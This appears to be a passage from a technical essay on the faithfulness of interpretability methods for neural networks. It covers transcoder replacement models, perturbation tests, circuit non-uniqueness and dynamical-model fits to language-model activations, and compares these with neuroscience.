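Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model and the original network agree when perturbed. To switch off a feature in the original network, they subtract its contribution from the MLP outputs.

In one test, they switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72, so the graphs usually identify which features most affect which others. But the test compared absolute sizes, so it could not show whether the graphs mislabeled excitation as inhibition or the reverse.

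In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activity. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37°), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Over subsequent layers, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its size became badly wrong, more so for larger transcoders. They suspect that holding the scaling factors fixed causes much of the error in size. Claims that one feature affects another in the next layer or two are therefore better supported than claims about a path through the whole network.

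The graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 contains one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The evidence for two paths is good, but the explanation of the exact answers is incomplete.

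These experiments are also easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues note that direct connections in the graph are almost guaranteed to pass, because the experiment holds the attention patterns fixed and adds up the same weights that the graph uses, so only the indirect effects are a real test. They also usually tried several ranges of layers for a perturbation and kept the one with the greatest effect, and they often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its natural activity to change the output. A response to such a push, like a response to strong stimulation of a brain area, is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal operation.

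### How sparsity favors the wrong steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he calls very preliminary, gives an example in which a transcoder learns a different algorithm from the network it imitates. The original network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two units per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data finds the same solution as the original network. Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the data. A transcoder trained on the new data developed a feature that responded specifically to p and produced p as its output, although the original network treats p like any other input.

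The penalty on active features explains why. The true solution needs three active features for p and the memorizing solution needs one, so if p makes up a fraction r of the data, memorizing it saves about 2λr in the average penalty. This fits Olah's finding that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty controls whether such features form.

We can follow the consequences in a simplified version in which inputs are never negative. Suppose the transcoder has the memorizing feature

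m = ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 5),

which adds m to each of the first three outputs, and replaces the feature for x₁ with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and likewise for x₂ and x₃. It is exactly right whenever only one of the three inputs is nonzero, and exactly right at p, where m = 1 and the other three features are silent. But for the input (1, 1, 0) it returns (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), and for (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) it returns 0.4 three times instead of 0.9. If such inputs are rare in the training data, the reconstruction error will hardly reveal the problem.

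The Jacobians of the two models differ even at p, where the outputs agree. In the original, each of the first three outputs has a slope of 1 with respect to its own input and 0 with respect to the other two. In the imitation, each has a slope of 2 with respect to all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective, and estimated it with little compute by comparing how both models respond to small changes in random directions. This removed the memorizing feature, though the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

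Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be the right target for real networks, which Olah believes represent more concepts than they have units. Part of the Jacobian would then come from concepts sharing units, and that part would not be worth imitating. Transcoders might also satisfy the new term without becoming faithful, by using barely active features with large weights.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the Jacobians of six transcoders trained on Google's Gemma 3 models agreed with those of the original models. In the late layers, the transcoders matched the models' local behavior less closely than a simpler substitute that keeps a small number of the original neurons, scoring 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement came from features that closely resembled single neurons. The other features, which are the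 main reason to train a transcoder, explained only about 0.1.

### Steps that disappear

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. Suppose that, for positive a, the MLP in one layer writes b = 2a and the MLP in the next layer reads b and writes c = 3b. Imitating both steps faithfully takes two active features, one in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature, active in the first layer with strength a, that writes 2a to b and 6a to c. It reconstructs both outputs perfectly with half the sparsity penalty, but in its graph a causes c directly and b has no effect on c.

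*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of error in a small network that computes a logical function in known steps. The transcoders could replace multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations and still match the network's behavior.

An ordinary perturbation experiment would not detect the missing step. If we raise a from 1 to 2, c rises from 6 to 12 in both models, so the graph seems correct. To detect the missing step, we have to raise a while holding b at 2. Then c stays at 6 in the original, but the replacement model predicts 12. This experiment is easy in an artificial network, but a researcher has to suspect that b matters before trying it.

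Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. When a model completed an analogy about capital cities, a graph built with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. If the original network contains this chain too, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

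Agreement between outputs therefore can't show that an imitation is good enough for finding circuits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no circuits of a certain kind in its smallest model, and it argues from 98.7% agreement that poor transcoders can't explain this. This doesn't follow, because an imitation could match every output and still have merged or skipped the steps that make up such a circuit.

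### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The memorizing transcoder makes errors on inputs that are rare in its training data, as fitted dynamical models do in regions the recordings don't cover. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how often similar errors occur when researchers simplify a network instead of training another model to imitate it.

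One study trained small two-layer language models to predict which bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a depth of at most 10. It then simplified the vectors that control attention in the second layer by projecting them onto the few directions that accounted for most of their variation. With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on nesting patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

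Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the token it already favored most. This version did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated how well the original generalizes.

The gaps were smaller in four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of these models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying one attention component that copies words from earlier in the text reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for unfamiliar languages. There was no clear gap for Java code that differed only in being more deeply nested.

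One likely reason is that important information can account for little of the variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example in which keeping two directions preserved an easy distinction perfectly, but accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. A latent model of a recording can lose a weak growing direction in the same way, and so turn a saddle into an attractor. Friedman and colleagues mention another parallel in neuroscience, where some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed their function.

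The networks in these experiments were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. But their test is easy to repeat at any scale. Before using a simplified model to explain unfamiliar behavior, a researcher can run both it and the original network on unfamiliar inputs and compare their predictions.

### Many circuits for one behavior

A network may also have more than one valid explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. They define a circuit as a part of the network that reproduces its behavior after everything else has been removed. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, 536 different sequences of logical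 operations were consistent with each circuit's activity, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Keeping only the simplest explanations still did not leave just one.

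The problem differs from the non-uniqueness of latent dynamics because Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in the network. Their explanations are alternative summaries of a known system, and the usual criteria were too weak to distinguish between them. A stricter criterion can help, such as one that requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found related ambiguity in real language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz asked questions that need two steps, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer. Replacing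 the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 chosen neurons and found that between one and eight neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough. So although changing the 12 neurons changes the answer, it would be wrong to call them "the" circuit.

Yavuz also shows that a standard control, comparing selected neurons with random ones, can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, which suggests a circuit for capitals. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The neurons were necessary, but there was no sign that they carried information about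 any particular city.

Scores for circuits can depend strongly on seemingly unimportant choices about how to remove the rest of the network, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* notes that methods which search for a useful part of a network can succeed on some image tasks even when the network's weights are random. The search itself can then create the circuit it reports. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a simple way to check for this.

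### Attractors in a language model's activations

Researchers can also fit a dynamical model to a language model's activations and look for attractors, or for regimes, which are stretches in which one simple rule applies. This is the closest parallel to fitting brain recordings, and the result depends on what they treat as time.

If the layers are treated as time steps, slow directions appear almost automatically, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and successive states are therefore similar whatever the network has learned. If the additions were unrelated to the current state, regressing each state on the previous one would give an eigenvalue of 1 in every direction, which looks like a perfect attractor of many dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues note that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially across layers in many models. Growth of 5% per layer could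 give a fitted eigenvalue of 1.05, which a researcher might report as an instability even though the network rescales the stream before using it. There is also no single rule whose fixed points could be found, because every layer has its own weights, and the next layer may change a state that one layer leaves unchanged.

If the tokens are the time steps, the network applies the same weights at every step but receives a new input with each token. A passage that stays on one topic supplies a slowly varying input, which can make the activations look as if they had slow dynamics of their own, as with a brain area. Attention adds a second problem. Because it lets the network use information from every earlier token, the activations at one token don't contain everything that determines the next ones. A model fitted to them has the same difficulty as a model fitted to recordings of only some of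 the neurons.

Two controls address these problems. The first is to run an untrained network with the same architecture on the same text and fit the same kind of model to it. Any attractor that appears in both fits probably comes from the text or the architecture. The second is to push the trained network's activations away from the supposed attractor and check whether the difference from an unpushed run on the same tokens shrinks at the predicted rate. The network produces practically the same activations every time it processes the same text, so comparing one pushed run with one unpushed run is enough to measure even a small effect, whereas a weak push to a brain area requires hundreds of trials.

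Without these two controls, a claim about attractors in a language model is a claim about the fitted model. Readers can ask for them, since anyone with access to the network's weights can run both.

### What can be checked in the original

Researchers who fit a small model to the activity of a larger recurrent network, as in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, can check the small model's fixed points even more directly. They can pass each fixed point through the readout to get a state of the larger network, calculate how fast the larger network moves from that state under the same input, and compare the two Jacobians. They can also search the larger network for fixed points with the method of Sussillo and Barak to see whether the small model missed any.

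| Obstacle | Brain recording | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded units | Usually most of the circuit | None |
| Unmeasured inputs | Common | None |
| Setting a chosen state | Possible for some neurons, with imprecise effects | Exact |
| Variation between repeated trials | Large | Practically none |
| Knowing which description is useful | Difficult | Still difficult |

The replacement models in circuit tracing usually provide features and paths to check, rather than fixed points. Each path can be tested, but there are millions of features, and the graphs omit some mechanisms. For example, if a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", a language model may predict "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the network attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention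 patterns fixed, so their method can't explain them. Other methods can recover the missing information from the network in simple cases like this one.

Defenders of replacement models reply that an approximate imitation is useful for generating hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as a source of hypotheses and test the interesting parts in the original network. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, in which an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts behavior or helps people control it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the replacement-model approach.

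This is a good reply for a mechanism that researchers have tested. If suppressing a group of features changes the answer as predicted, it matters little that the transcoder reproduces only half of the next tokens. The reply is weaker for mechanisms that the replacement model leaves out, because nobody tests a hypothesis that the graph never suggested. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request written with scrambled letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Researchers looking for a hidden mechanism therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it just because the graph doesn't show it.

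Neuroscientists can defend fitted models in the same way, since experimenters used the line attractor inferred from the mouse hypothalamus to choose which neurons to stimulate. But the stimulation experiment required new animals, a new apparatus and a substitute for the original behavior. The corresponding test of a path in a language model takes a few runs of a program, so researchers have much less excuse for publishing the path without it.
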